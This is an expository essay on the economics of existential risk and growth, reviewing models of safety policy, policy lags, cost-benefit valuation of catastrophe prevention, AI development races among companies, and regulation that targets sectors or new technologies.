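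The value of the wealth again depends on γ. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a world in which transformative AI speeds up growth, extinction risk builds up as consumption rises, and nobody acts to reduce that risk. If the parameter corresponding to γ is above 1, the planner tolerates very little risk, however large the boost to growth, and would essentially never choose the technology. At values around or below 1, faster growth makes the technology more attractive. But long-run survival in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model requires γ to be above 1, so the preferences that make growth safe under good policy also make it not worth the risk when there is no policy.

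Spending a fixed share of income on safety, even a generous one, is hardly better than spending nothing, because it only delays the hazard. If people gave up 10 percent of their potential consumption forever, the hazard would be 19 percent lower in every year but would still grow by 2 percent a year, so it would reach any given level about ten and a half years later. To do more than delay the hazard, safety spending has to take a rising share of potential consumption.

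Speed would help even without regulation if advanced technology were safe when nobody restricted its use. This cannot happen under the simulation's assumption that technology always makes the world more dangerous unless policy tightens.

### Safety that improves with the calendar

Some safety measures take time and can't be hurried by getting rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which these are the only measures there are:

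δ = A·x, with x = (1+t)^(−2)

Here x is an index of policies and tools that make the world safer each year, independently of the accelerating technology. If A grows like (1+t)^k, the hazard is (1+t)^(k−2), which adds up to 1/(1−k) over all future time when k is below 1. At k = 0.5 the sum is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. At k = 0.75 the sum is 4 and the chance is under 2 percent. If k reaches 1, the sum is infinite. An acceleration that raises k from below 1 to above it therefore reduces the chance of survival to zero, even though safety improves on the same schedule as before.

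The same thing happens less dramatically in the simulation if x follows its optimal path by date, as if a government used expected technology growth to calculate the best level of safety for every future year, wrote the schedule into law, and stuck to it. If technology leaps ten years ahead today, each later year has 22 percent more technology than the government expected, and so a 22 percent higher hazard. Cumulative risk rises from 0.43 to about 0.53, and the survival probability drops from 65 percent to about 59 percent.

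If the planner responds, the same leap raises survival by 0.7 points. The loss is much larger than this gain because a leap lets society skip only ten years of risk, while an unresponsive policy does damage in every future year.

Real policy would presumably respond to some extent. Suppose the leap in technology also brings the safety schedule forward, but by fewer than ten years. By the rough method, cumulative risk rises unless the schedule moves forward by at least nine years. The requirement is this demanding because the hazard falls only slowly even under optimal policy. In the long run, technology raises the hazard by 2 percent a year and mitigation lowers it by 2.4 percent, so a fairly small shortfall in the response is enough to cancel the net decline of 0.4 percent.

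A society where safety improves slowly doesn't have to slow growth. It could speed up safety directly by paying for more research or revising the schedule, but it would have to do so deliberately, because growth alone won't bring it about.

### Policy that follows wealth after a delay

In the last case, the planner responds fully to wealth, but L years late. After a ten-year leap, the hazard is 22 percent higher for L years, because safety is still at the level suited to the old, lower wealth. Policy then catches up, and society is back on its old path, ten years ahead. If the hazard is roughly constant at h, the delay adds 0.22·h·L to cumulative risk, while the skipped decade removes 10·h. These are equal when L is about 45 years. If the hazard is falling by 0.4 percent a year, the skipped decade is a little safer than the years before it, and the break-even lag is about 41 years.

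The forty-year figure depends on the 2 percent growth rate. For a brief acceleration, the longest tolerable policy lag is one divided by the yearly rate at which the hazard would grow if policy did not change. At 2 percent, this is 50 years. If the hazard would double every ten years, the tolerable lag is about 14 years, and if it would double every two years, about three. A legislature that takes five years to respond would be too slow only in the last case.

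However, the break-even lag matters only after policy has begun to act. In the simulation's present, the planner gives up nothing for safety, so technology has no policy to get ahead of, and the ten-year leap lowers cumulative risk by about 0.012 regardless of the lag. The real world already has some safety policy, so this result is less reassuring in practice.

Even when a lag leaves the case for speed intact, it greatly increases risk. A 45-year lag roughly triples the hazard at a given level of technology and cuts survival from 62 percent to about 29 percent. These figures are almost the same as for κ = 0.25 because, with steady growth of 2 percent and v held fixed, a planner who responds correctly but 45 years late chooses the same x every year as one who responds at once but gives catastrophe 26 percent of its proper weight. The two planners' safety spending would be identical in both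 level and growth rate. Their choices differ only when growth changes. The planner who undervalues catastrophe then adjusts immediately, so speed helps, while the late planner doesn't adjust for 45 years, so speed brings no benefit.

### Which institutions resemble each case

Free-riding between countries is the most natural source of a constant κ. Each government counts only its own share of the loss, and that share stays about the same as the world gets richer. Voters who care about their own lives but give no weight to future generations would have a similar effect. In both cases the government still wants more safety as its people become richer, so growth helps, though slowly.

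Rivalry can be worse than free-riding. One participant in the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that fear of being conquered can motivate spending on war and dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are". In the simulation, the planner gives up consumption for safety, which reduces welfare less as people get richer. A state in an arms race gives up its position relative to a rival, and there is no obvious reason for that to matter less as both get richer. Its x could then stay near 1 indefinitely. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note, against the strictest version of this case, that the share of potential consumption given up for existential safety has only increased as technology has advanced, although the increase could still be far too slow.

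Safety research on frontier AI may be close to the calendar case. In Gan's model, knowledge of how to make AI safe grows with the share of computing power that a company devotes to safety research, not the total amount, so a company with ten times the computers that devotes the same share learns no faster. In the paper's numerical scenario, keeping the final system under a monthly risk limit takes about 17 months of learning, even with every computer working on safety. Developing that system at full speed takes 18 months. Much of the safety work would therefore have to happen before development, or development would have to take longer.

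That is a modelling assumption, though, and Gan also cites an argument against the view that safety progress depends only on calendar time. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks that safety researchers get much more done with current models than they could with those of a few years earlier. If he is right, acceleration brings some safety gains, though nobody knows whether they are enough.

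Pandemic preparedness looks more like a lag. In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh lists SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika as warnings that new pathogens could spread quickly. SARS spread internationally in 2003, yet by early 2020 many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity, so the response was at least 17 years late. That lag is well below 45 years and would do little to weaken the case for speed if biological danger grew by 2 percent a year, but it is already too long if the danger would double every decade under unchanged rules.

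A society can also collapse before its lag ends. Leigh retells Jared Diamond's account of the Norse settlers in Greenland, who kept relying on cattle and hay as the climate cooled, while the nearby Inuit lived by fishing and hunting. Perhaps the Norse would have adapted eventually, but their settlement vanished first, so for them it was no different from never adapting.

Most real institutions combine these patterns. A government may give too little weight to catastrophic risk, respond late to the part it does consider, and depend on research that can't be hurried. Its overall spending on safety is weak evidence of which problem dominates.

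### How far the four cases depend on the model

The slow decline in the hazard is probably the simulation's most fragile feature. Another version in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's appendix derives the hazard from separate safeguards. Each unit of consumption could cause a catastrophe, but only if every safeguard assigned to it fails, and each safeguard has a fixed, independent chance of failing. Adding safeguards therefore cuts the risk very quickly. With the same growth rate and γ, the hazard eventually falls by 1 percent a year instead of 0.4 percent.

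In this version, undervaluation at κ = 0.1 makes the long-run hazard about ten times too high, rather than 6.3 times, but growth makes up for it in about 230 years instead of 460. The trend is the same as under correct policy, so speed still helps. A society with no policy gains nothing from the better safeguards, because it never uses them.

The four cases also include only state risk. Transition risk weakens the case for speed more when policy is lax. Once an optimal planner has started spending on safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ, the exponent on the speed of progress, is below 5. The limit is that high because the planner responds to faster progress by spending more on safety. If x never changes, or changes only with the date, the limit falls to 1.

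If κ is constant, the limit of 5 still applies once mitigation has begun. But at κ = 0.1, mitigation begins in about 102 years instead of 25, and the limit is 1 until then. Undervaluation can therefore overturn the case for speed for about a century if most of the danger comes from developing new technology and haste makes that development more dangerous.

Policy may also respond to accidents rather than to wealth or the date, since governments often tighten rules after an accident. If more advanced technology causes more small accidents before any large one, acceleration also brings these warnings forward, and safety may follow technology more closely than any of the unresponsive cases suggests. This works only for dangers that give survivable warnings, and only if governments respond before the larger accident.

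Finally, the simulation covers only balanced acceleration along a single path of technology. An earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model let a planner divide researchers between risky and protective technologies, and faster growth still seemed to lower risk when the planner divided them well. A lax government is unlikely to divide them well. If it gives too little weight to the risk of catastrophe when it regulates products, it probably does the same when it funds research. A later, richer and more careful government may then have technology that is harder to make safe.

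## How far safety falls short, and whether it follows wealth

Whoever pays for safety usually gets only a small part of the benefit. Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so when the US government lowers the risk of a global catastrophe, about 96 percent of the people it protects are foreigners who paid nothing. A private laboratory or AI company has even less reason to pay, since most of the harm from an accident would fall on outsiders.

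Politics adds a problem of timing. A minister who funds a ten-year programme against pandemics spends the money now but will probably leave office before anyone benefits, and many of the people who would gain most have not been born yet. Rivalry makes these problems worse, because a company or state that slows down to be careful may lose to one that doesn't.

Growth can make up for a shortfall in safety only if safety still rises with wealth, so the case for acceleration depends on whether it does and on how large the shortfall is.

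### Does the world behave like one planner?

Carl Shulman, who studies catastrophic risk, thinks these problems undermine the growth model. In the forum discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, he objects that treating safety policy as the choice of a single world planner is "assuming away approximately all of the problem". Such a planner would have no nuclear weapons, because it would have nobody to fight. After SARS it would have bought enough surveillance and protective equipment to stop COVID-19, and it would spend much more than the world now does on renewable energy and AI safety. Shulman blames the difference on externalities and conflict. He thinks the world could combine very low risk with high consumption if it solved those problems, and that getting richer won't help much unless it does.

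One respondent agreed that the world spends too little on safety but blamed impatience more than countries' neglect of foreigners. The United States might pay ten times as much for safety if it cared about foreigners as much as about its own citizens, but many thousands of times as much if it stopped discounting the future. Shulman answered that patience also makes the outcome of a conflict matter more. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, for example, some scientists favoured a preventive war because they feared totalitarian rule in the long run.

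Aschenbrenner defended growth on different grounds. He agreed that extra safety spending might well do more good today than extra growth, but argued that its effect might be temporary, while even one year of slightly faster growth makes people permanently richer and so permanently willing to pay more for safety. This argument assumes that people's willingness to pay turns into policy, which Shulman disputes. Trammell, who supervised the draft, suggested extending the model to a world where each country sets its own safety spending, to compare the value of better coordination with the value of growth. The December 2025 abstract by Trammell and Aschenbrenner still describes the wealth effect as a change in what "a planner" will pay.

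### What ordinary cost-benefit rules would pay for

To decide how much a lower risk of death is worth, governments estimate what people pay to avoid small risks, for example from the extra wages in dangerous jobs, and scale this up to the value of a statistical life. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

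Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, apply this method to disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start from Ord's estimates for the coming century of 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 10 percent for AI. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade if spread evenly. The average American would then have about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

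The measures they recommend include prototype vaccines, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. They calculate the value of the package as follows:

- It costs less than $400 billion over ten years and lowers the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so this saves at least 181,500 American lives on average.
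- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
- If all the costs come at the start of the decade and all the benefits at the end, discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion.

The package easily passes a cost-benefit test even on these cautious assumptions. About 80 percent of the years of life it saves would go to Americans who are already alive, so the result hardly depends on caring about future generations. If the measures lower the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think is more realistic, the benefits are more than five times the costs.

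The argument depends on the estimate that the measures would reduce risk by 0.1 percentage points, which is a judgment. Shulman and Thornley defend it by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the present world and accept that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The package would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points. The pandemic measures have a firmer basis, because pandemics as bad as COVID-19 have happened about once a century and COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, which is more than those measures would cost.

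The same arithmetic also illustrates free riding. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a measure that costs $1 trillion and lowers risk by 0.1 percentage points. On the cautious figures, the United States should reject it because Americans would gain only $646 billion, but a group of countries should accept it if they split the cost.

A benefit-cost ratio also gives a rough idea of κ, the fraction of a catastrophe's true cost that a government takes into account. A government that understood a measure with a ratio of 5 and still rejected it would be acting as though κ were below 0.2. In the simulation, a κ that low would cut the chance of survival by more than half. But a government might also reject the measure because it doubts the risk estimates, so the rejection alone doesn't show that κ is low.

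Actual spending is hard to measure. Ord estimates that the world spends about $100 million a year, or roughly a millionth of world output, specifically on existential risk. The measures that Shulman and Thornley propose for the United States alone would cost up to 400 times as much. But Ord's figure understates total effort if one also counts the output lost through bans, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner do. For example, it leaves out the cost of restricting nuclear materials and most government spending on disease surveillance, because that spending is mainly for controlling ordinary outbreaks.

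### Is 8 percent of GDP too much?

The largest recommendation comes from *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (Jones, 2025), which considers only AI. Jones begins with COVID-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans. People fought it by cutting economic activity by nearly 4 percent of GDP. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

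In Jones's model, AI poses a single risk of extinction at the end of a period of about ten years, and society can spend money beforehand to reduce it. His formula is equivalent to

remaining risk = D·(1 − f) + D·f·(1 − r)^m

where D is the risk without any spending, f is the share of it that money could ever remove, r is the fraction of that share that one full year's GDP would remove, and m is the number of years' GDP that society spends. In the baseline case, D is 1 percent and both f and r are one half. Jones finds that the best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years.

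He also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen parameters, giving no weight to future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. The zeros came mostly where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it.

However, the March 2025 draft seems to undercount the cost. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of output and lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones values the life people would have left at the end of the decade at roughly 120 years of consumption, so the reduction is worth 0.0033 × 120, or about 0.4 years of output, a quarter of the cost. The calculation appears to measure benefits in years of output but costs as a share of output over the whole ten-year period. If both are measured in years, the first dollar spent on safety in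 the baseline case returns about 42 cents, and the best policy is to spend nothing.

Spending 1 percent of GDP on safety can still be right if the spending works better than the baseline assumes. With the other baseline values unchanged, safety spending is worthwhile only if a full year's GDP spent on it would remove more than about 81 percent of the removable risk. If that amount would remove 90 percent, the optimal spending is about 1.3 percent of GDP a year, and if it would remove 99 percent, about 2.1 percent.

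Shulman and Thornley are much more optimistic about the first measures a government would take. Their package costs about 1.4 percent of one year's American GDP and removes about 5 percent of the risk, roughly eleven times what the same spending removes in Jones's baseline. That is plausible where a government has neglected a danger, because the cheapest precautions are still available. Such high initial returns would also explain how spending a small fraction of 1 percent of GDP could be clearly worthwhile while spending 8 percent remains doubtful.

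### How a race removes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Because precautions slow a team down, its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

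A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone can see that the leader's capability exceeds the second team's by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, and its payoff for doing so is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is s·(1 − e). It prefers to let the leader win if

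s·(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader therefore chooses s = Δ/e, the highest level of safety that doesn't tempt its rival to overtake, or complete safety if Δ is at least e. With e = 0.8 and a lead of Δ = 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.25, so three races in four end in disaster. A lead of 0.4 lowers that to one in two, and at a lead of 0.8 the leader is completely safe. The leader wins in every case, so the threat of being overtaken is enough to make it cut safety.

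Knowing the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level, μ/(e·n), where n is the number of teams and μ is the highest capability a team can have. For two teams with μ and e equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent. It rises to 67 percent if the teams can see each other's capabilities, because they will often find that they are closely matched.

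In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous AI capabilities, and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month, in "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the model, in which the leader is only as careful as its lead allows. The episode doesn't show how much safety the pledge had been providing, and a company that simply found the pledge expensive could give the same explanation.

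The pledge might also have influenced rivals. The model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* shows that a firm can benefit from committing to slower and safer development, because its competitors should respond by slowing down too, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the paper's economists work. But competitors have to believe the commitment, and they have little reason to believe one that the company can withdraw when the race gets close.

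It is less clear whether fewer competitors would make a race safer. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, each additional firm leads the others to put more of their resources into speed. With enough firms, all of them continue even when building artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In an earlier paper by Polborn (2025), one of those colleagues, additional players instead reduce recklessness. The danger there comes from having at least two competitors, and the most reckless of them determines which levels of activity are possible in equilibrium. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually increase the danger. They can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than haste, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that doesn't need to cut corners. These models therefore have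 different implications for whether a regulator should let two AI companies merge.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, because winning may not give anyone a decisive advantage over the losers and cooperation would protect each side better. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the enmity between competitors (e) would be smaller than they think. A smaller lead would then be enough for full safety, but only once the competitors changed their minds, since they act on the enmity they feel.

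### Can wealth end a race?

Armstrong and colleagues' model does not depend on how rich the teams are. Currie's draft paper *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (2026) combines their race with Jones's earlier model of growth and risk. Two teams choose how much AI to use. More AI makes everyone richer but more likely to die, and the loser gets a smaller share of the resulting consumption than the winner. As both teams get richer, the extra consumption from winning matters less to them, while the extra risk of overtaking stays the same. The wealth effect eventually stops the race because the second team comes to prefer losing.

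But it may take a very long time. In Currie's example, each unit of AI use raises consumption by about 10 percent and adds about 1 percent to the risk. People start out valuing a year of life at six times a year's consumption. A planner would stop increasing AI use when that ratio reached 10. Two racing teams, where the loser gives up 30 percent of consumption and the leader is 1.8 units ahead, would keep increasing it until the ratio reached about 20.

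| | Planner | Race with a lead of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life when AI use stops growing, in years of consumption | 10 | 20 |
| Growth in consumption | 55 times | about 1 million times |
| Chance of survival | 67 percent | 25 percent |

Doubling the lead to 3.6 units is enough to restore the planner's choice. So wealth and a large lead can both restore safety in this model, but a large lead does it much sooner.

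The result also depends on how much the loser would lose. Currie bases his estimate on the Second World War, whose losers did not stay poor for long. By 1980, Japan's GDP per person was about 77 percent of the American level. Shulman is concerned with states that fear conquest, in which they would lose far more. If losing meant giving up 90 percent of consumption, the race would continue until a year of life was worth about 129 years of consumption, and the chance of surviving until then would be close to zero.

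A higher risk of disaster doesn't necessarily stop a race either. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "cancellation effect." If a catastrophe would kill a competitor whether or not it takes part, the danger counts equally against racing and staying out, so it doesn't affect the decision, however patient the competitor is. The paper also cites a result from *The Economics of p(doom)* that people who think they may not live to see the future discount it more heavily, and so invest less in making it safe.

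Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving every firm more resources always speeds up the arrival of AGI, but that the effect on the risk once AGI arrives depends on how many firms there are. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors can use some of the extra money for safety, while firms in a crowded market spend it on speed, which makes a disaster more likely. Growing wealth could therefore raise or lower the safety of frontier AI, depending on the number of serious competitors.

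### How fast the value of life rises with income

Even without rivalry, people have to want more safety as they get richer, and want it strongly enough. The condition for optimal policy in the growth model shows how strongly. Once the planner has begun to buy safety, it can be written as

δ = 1/(β·R)

where δ and β are the hazard rate and the effectiveness of safety spending, as before, and R is the value of people's remaining lives in years of consumption. With β = 2 and Jones's figure of 180 for R, the planner should accept a hazard of about 0.28 percent a year. If R doubles, the acceptable hazard halves.

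R grows only if the value of life rises by more than 1 percent when income rises by 1 percent, which means its income elasticity is above 1. If the elasticity is exactly 1, R and the hazard rate stay constant, and catastrophe is eventually certain. The simulation sets γ to 1.5, which implies an elasticity of at least 1.5.

Most estimates are lower. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) used studies of wages in dangerous jobs and found an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and slightly above 1 in other countries. A later study by Viscusi and Masterman, based on surveys that asked people directly what they would pay, again found about 1 across countries. *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940–1980* (Costa and Kahn, 2004) followed American wages over four decades and found 1.5 to 1.7.

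The difference matters a great deal in the model, where a doubling of income raises the acceptable hazard by about a third if the elasticity is 0.6 and lowers it by about a third if the elasticity is 1.6. Costa and Kahn's method is closer to what the growth model describes, because they observed a whole society getting richer, whereas many of the other studies compare richer and poorer people at one time. But they studied only one country over 40 years, and laws and working conditions also changed in that time, so their result is weak support for a claim about centuries.

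Government agencies partly account for rising wealth when they set safety rules. Shulman and Thornley report that the US Environmental Protection Agency's value of a statistical life, adjusted for inflation and for growth in real incomes, was about $12.2 million in 2021. An agency that updates this number will approve stricter rules as the country gets richer, without needing a new law. But the number affects only the dangers that agencies assess with a cost-benefit analysis.

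### Pollution and accidents as precedents

Pollution offers a more direct test, since governments have regulated it for a long time at many levels of income. *Economic Growth and the Environment* (Grossman and Krueger 1995) compared air and river pollution across countries and found that most kinds rose with income at first and then fell, with the turning point usually coming before income per person reached $8,000 in 1985 dollars. This pattern is called the environmental Kuznets curve, and the existential risk Kuznets curve is modeled on it.

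Later researchers questioned the environmental Kuznets curve. In *Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve*, Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson (2002) reanalyzed the air pollution data with more cities and years and found that the curve depended heavily on which places and years they included and on the exact form of the equation. In *The Rise and Fall of the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, David Stern (2004) concluded that there was little evidence that countries follow a common path as they get richer. He noted that poorer countries sometimes adopt rich countries' standards after only a short delay. If so, the date and the example of other countries can matter as much as a country's own wealth.

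The kind of pollution also matters. Smoke harms the people who live near it, and they can vote for a government that will reduce it. Carbon dioxide harms everyone, and world emissions have continued to rise with income even though many rich countries have cut theirs. Existential risk also affects everyone, so the success with smoke is a poor guide to whether it will fall as incomes rise.

Governments also tighten rules after disasters, whatever their country's income. In 1937 the liquid medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. Within a year, although the economy was in recession, Congress required companies to provide evidence that new drugs were safe before selling them. The COVID-19 response that Jones uses as his benchmark fits the same pattern. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP once people around them were dying, but had spent much less on preparation beforehand.

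If most safety rules are adopted in response to accidents, comparing wealth and regulation over the long run can be misleading. A country that grows richer over a century will also have accidents during that time, so its rules will tighten as its income rises even if income has no effect on them. Growth might still help by making a country more willing to pay for strict rules after an accident. But in a race to develop a technology, an accident may change little, because winning remains just as valuable.

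No one can tell from the historical record whether safety has kept up with wealth when the disaster in question has never happened. Shulman and Thornley rely instead on near misses, statistical models and trends in technology, which give widely varying answers. One estimate they cite puts the yearly risk of a war between the United States and Russia, arising from a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, at between 0.02 and 0.5 percent. The chance of getting through 81 years without such a war is 98 percent at the lower figure and 67 percent at the higher one. Eighty-one years without one are therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure, and they would be about as likely whether the risk had halved as governments got richer or had stayed the same.

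## Measures aimed at the wrong target

A government willing to sacrifice some progress for safety still has to decide what to restrict. If it restricts activities that cause little of the danger, it slows progress and gains little protection. The slowdown may even raise cumulative risk.

### The break-even test

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formula for the risk per unit of technology, δ/Ȧ, gives a simple way to compare these effects. Suppose a measure removes a share r of the hazard and costs a share s of the speed of progress. The hazard rate falls to (1 − r)·δ and the speed falls to (1 − s)·Ȧ. Over any stretch of technology where the measure applies, it therefore multiplies state risk by

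(1 − r)/(1 − s)

The measure lowers state risk only if r is greater than s. If some of the danger comes from developing new technology, slower progress also lowers the hazard rate directly, by an amount that depends on the exponent ζ. The factor is then

(1 − r)·(1 − s)^(ζ−1)

The table compares two measures that each slow progress by 10 percent. One removes 30 percent of the hazard and the other removes 5 percent.

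| ζ | r = 30 percent, s = 10 percent | r = 5 percent, s = 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | 0.78 times | 1.06 times |
| 0.5 | 0.74 times | 1.00 times |
| 1 | 0.70 times | 0.95 times |
| 1.5 | 0.66 times | 0.90 times |

The measure that removes 30 percent of the hazard lowers cumulative risk in every row. The measure that removes 5 percent lowers it only if ζ is above about 0.51, and raises it if all the danger is state risk. Nobody has measured ζ, so a government can be much more confident that the better-targeted measure will lower risk.

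Each measure in a package has to pass this test separately, because the package can pass even if one measure fails. Together, these two measures multiply state risk by 0.82, which looks like a success, but the 30 percent measure alone would have multiplied it by 0.78.

The choice of what a measure targets matters more here than how strict it is. Suppose one field of research creates 90 percent of the hazard and 10 percent of general progress, and all other research accounts for the rest. Halving the work in the dangerous field multiplies state risk by 0.55/0.95, or 0.58, while halving all the other work multiplies it by 0.95/0.55, or 1.73.

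The test leaves out wealth effects. If slower growth leads society to spend less on safety, the correct threshold for r is somewhat higher than s. If safety instead improves with time regardless of progress, the test is too strict for measures that slow progress.

### Which sectors should wait

The break-even test treats technology as a single path, but a general-purpose technology such as AI can be harmless in one industry and dangerous in another. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy where each sector can either keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have seriously harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology is. All of these sectors would then be better off going back to the old technology, but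 some can't. For example, schools might be unable to withdraw AI chatbots even after it became clear that the chatbots harmed learning.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one is mildly reassuring. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability that the technology is harmful in this way is 20 percent, and if it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years the probability has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. A sector should adopt the new technology once

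extra output now > p·λ·η·L

Here p is the current probability that the technology is harmful, λ is the yearly chance that the disaster arrives if the technology is harmful, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. L is the loss from being stuck, the difference in value between returning to the old technology and keeping the new one with all its future damage.

Sectors where the damage would be small should therefore adopt early, and sectors where it would be large should wait until p has fallen. The table applies the model's formula to the example, in which the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have adopted can't switch back.

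| Yearly growth advantage of the new technology | Adoption by year 20 | By year 30 | By year 40 | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 percentage points | 3 percent | 29 percent | 78 percent | about year 43 |
| 1.8 percentage points | 5 percent | 14 percent | 30 percent | about year 59 |

Society should take longer to adopt a faster-improving technology if the damage grows with the technology's capability, because the technology then does more harm to any sector that cannot stop using it. Most of its benefits also lie far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses relatively little of them. If the damage is a fixed amount instead, adoption should be much quicker, and faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

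Firms adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they bear themselves. Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with firms that count the square root of the true damage, so a firm in a sector where damage is four times output acts as if the damage were only twice output. With the smaller growth advantage, about 92 percent of sectors would adopt by year 30, when only 29 percent should.

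A tax on using the technology can correct this if each sector's rate equals the expected damage that its firms ignore. In the sector just described, the right tax is about 19 percent of output in year 30 and 12 percent in year 40. Each firm then faces the full social cost of its choice and adopts at the right time.

A uniform tax delays every sector's adoption of a technology but can't change the order in which sectors adopt it, because the firms that bear the least damage themselves still go first. The tax works if those sectors also do the least damage to society. But Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Any uniform tax high enough to delay the platforms would delay a hospital that pays for its own mistakes even longer. If the private and social rankings are exact opposites, the best uniform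 tax prevents every sector from adopting the technology until a certain date and then allows them all to adopt it.

When separate tax rates for each sector are impractical, Acemoglu and Lensman propose temporarily banning the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm and letting the other sectors choose freely. They prove that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation if firms in every sector ignore part of the damage. Combining the ban with a uniform tax generally works better than either alone. The ban also requires less information than separate taxes, since the government only has to identify the most dangerous sectors and choose when the ban ends.

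The case for waiting assumes that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that this may be wrong, because early use might reveal problems that nobody would otherwise find. They also assume that the old technology is harmless, so in their model waiting endangers nobody. Many actual regulations rest on the same assumption with less justification.

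### Strict with the new and lenient with the old

*Exorcists vs. Gatekeepers in Risk Regulation* (Huber, 1983) describes how US law tends to regulate a hazard according to its age. For old hazards, an agency sets standards, and companies carry on until the agency shows that something is dangerous and tells them to change it. New products are screened, so a company has to prove that its product is safe before selling it. When nobody knows whether a product is dangerous, this system keeps it off the market if it is new but allows it to stay if it is old.

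Agencies also take costs into account more often for old hazards. In a 1981 case about cotton dust, the Supreme Court approved a workplace standard under which, by the agency's estimate, 15 percent of textile workers would still develop the lung disease byssinosis. A stricter standard would have cost the industry too much. By contrast, Huber gives the example of a pesticide that is completely safe but needs $20 million of tests. A manufacturer that expects to earn only $19 million from it will never apply for a licence, and farmers will keep using the older products.

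Huber thinks this double standard persists mainly for political reasons. Cleaning up an old hazard costs existing companies money and takes familiar products away from consumers, and both groups complain. When an agency keeps a new product off the market, the people who would have benefited usually never find out.

There is also an economic argument for treating new things more strictly. *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) studies rules that are stricter for plants and products that enter service later. It points out that, in the short term, building pollution controls into a new plant is often cheaper than adding them to an old one. But companies can respond to such rules by keeping their old plants open. *Redistributing Risk* (1985), an article in the magazine *Regulation*, makes the related point that new power plants displace both the power and the risk that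 older plants would have produced.

Suppose an old plant emits 10 tonnes of a pollutant a year and a new one would emit 4. A stricter rule for new plants cuts the new plant's emissions to 2 tonnes a year but makes the owner postpone replacement. Over 40 years, replacing the plant immediately under the milder rule produces 160 tonnes. Replacing it after D years under the stricter rule produces 10·D + 2·(40 − D) tonnes, which is more than 160 if the delay is longer than ten years.

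American coal plants show that this effect can be large. Since the 1970s, a programme called New Source Review has imposed tougher emission limits on new plants than on existing ones. The exemption made an old boiler an estimated 1.5 percentage points more likely to survive another year and led it to run about 800 more hours a year. Exempt boilers would have emitted about a third less under the rules for new plants. The extra sulphur dioxide alone may have cost society up to $65 billion a year.

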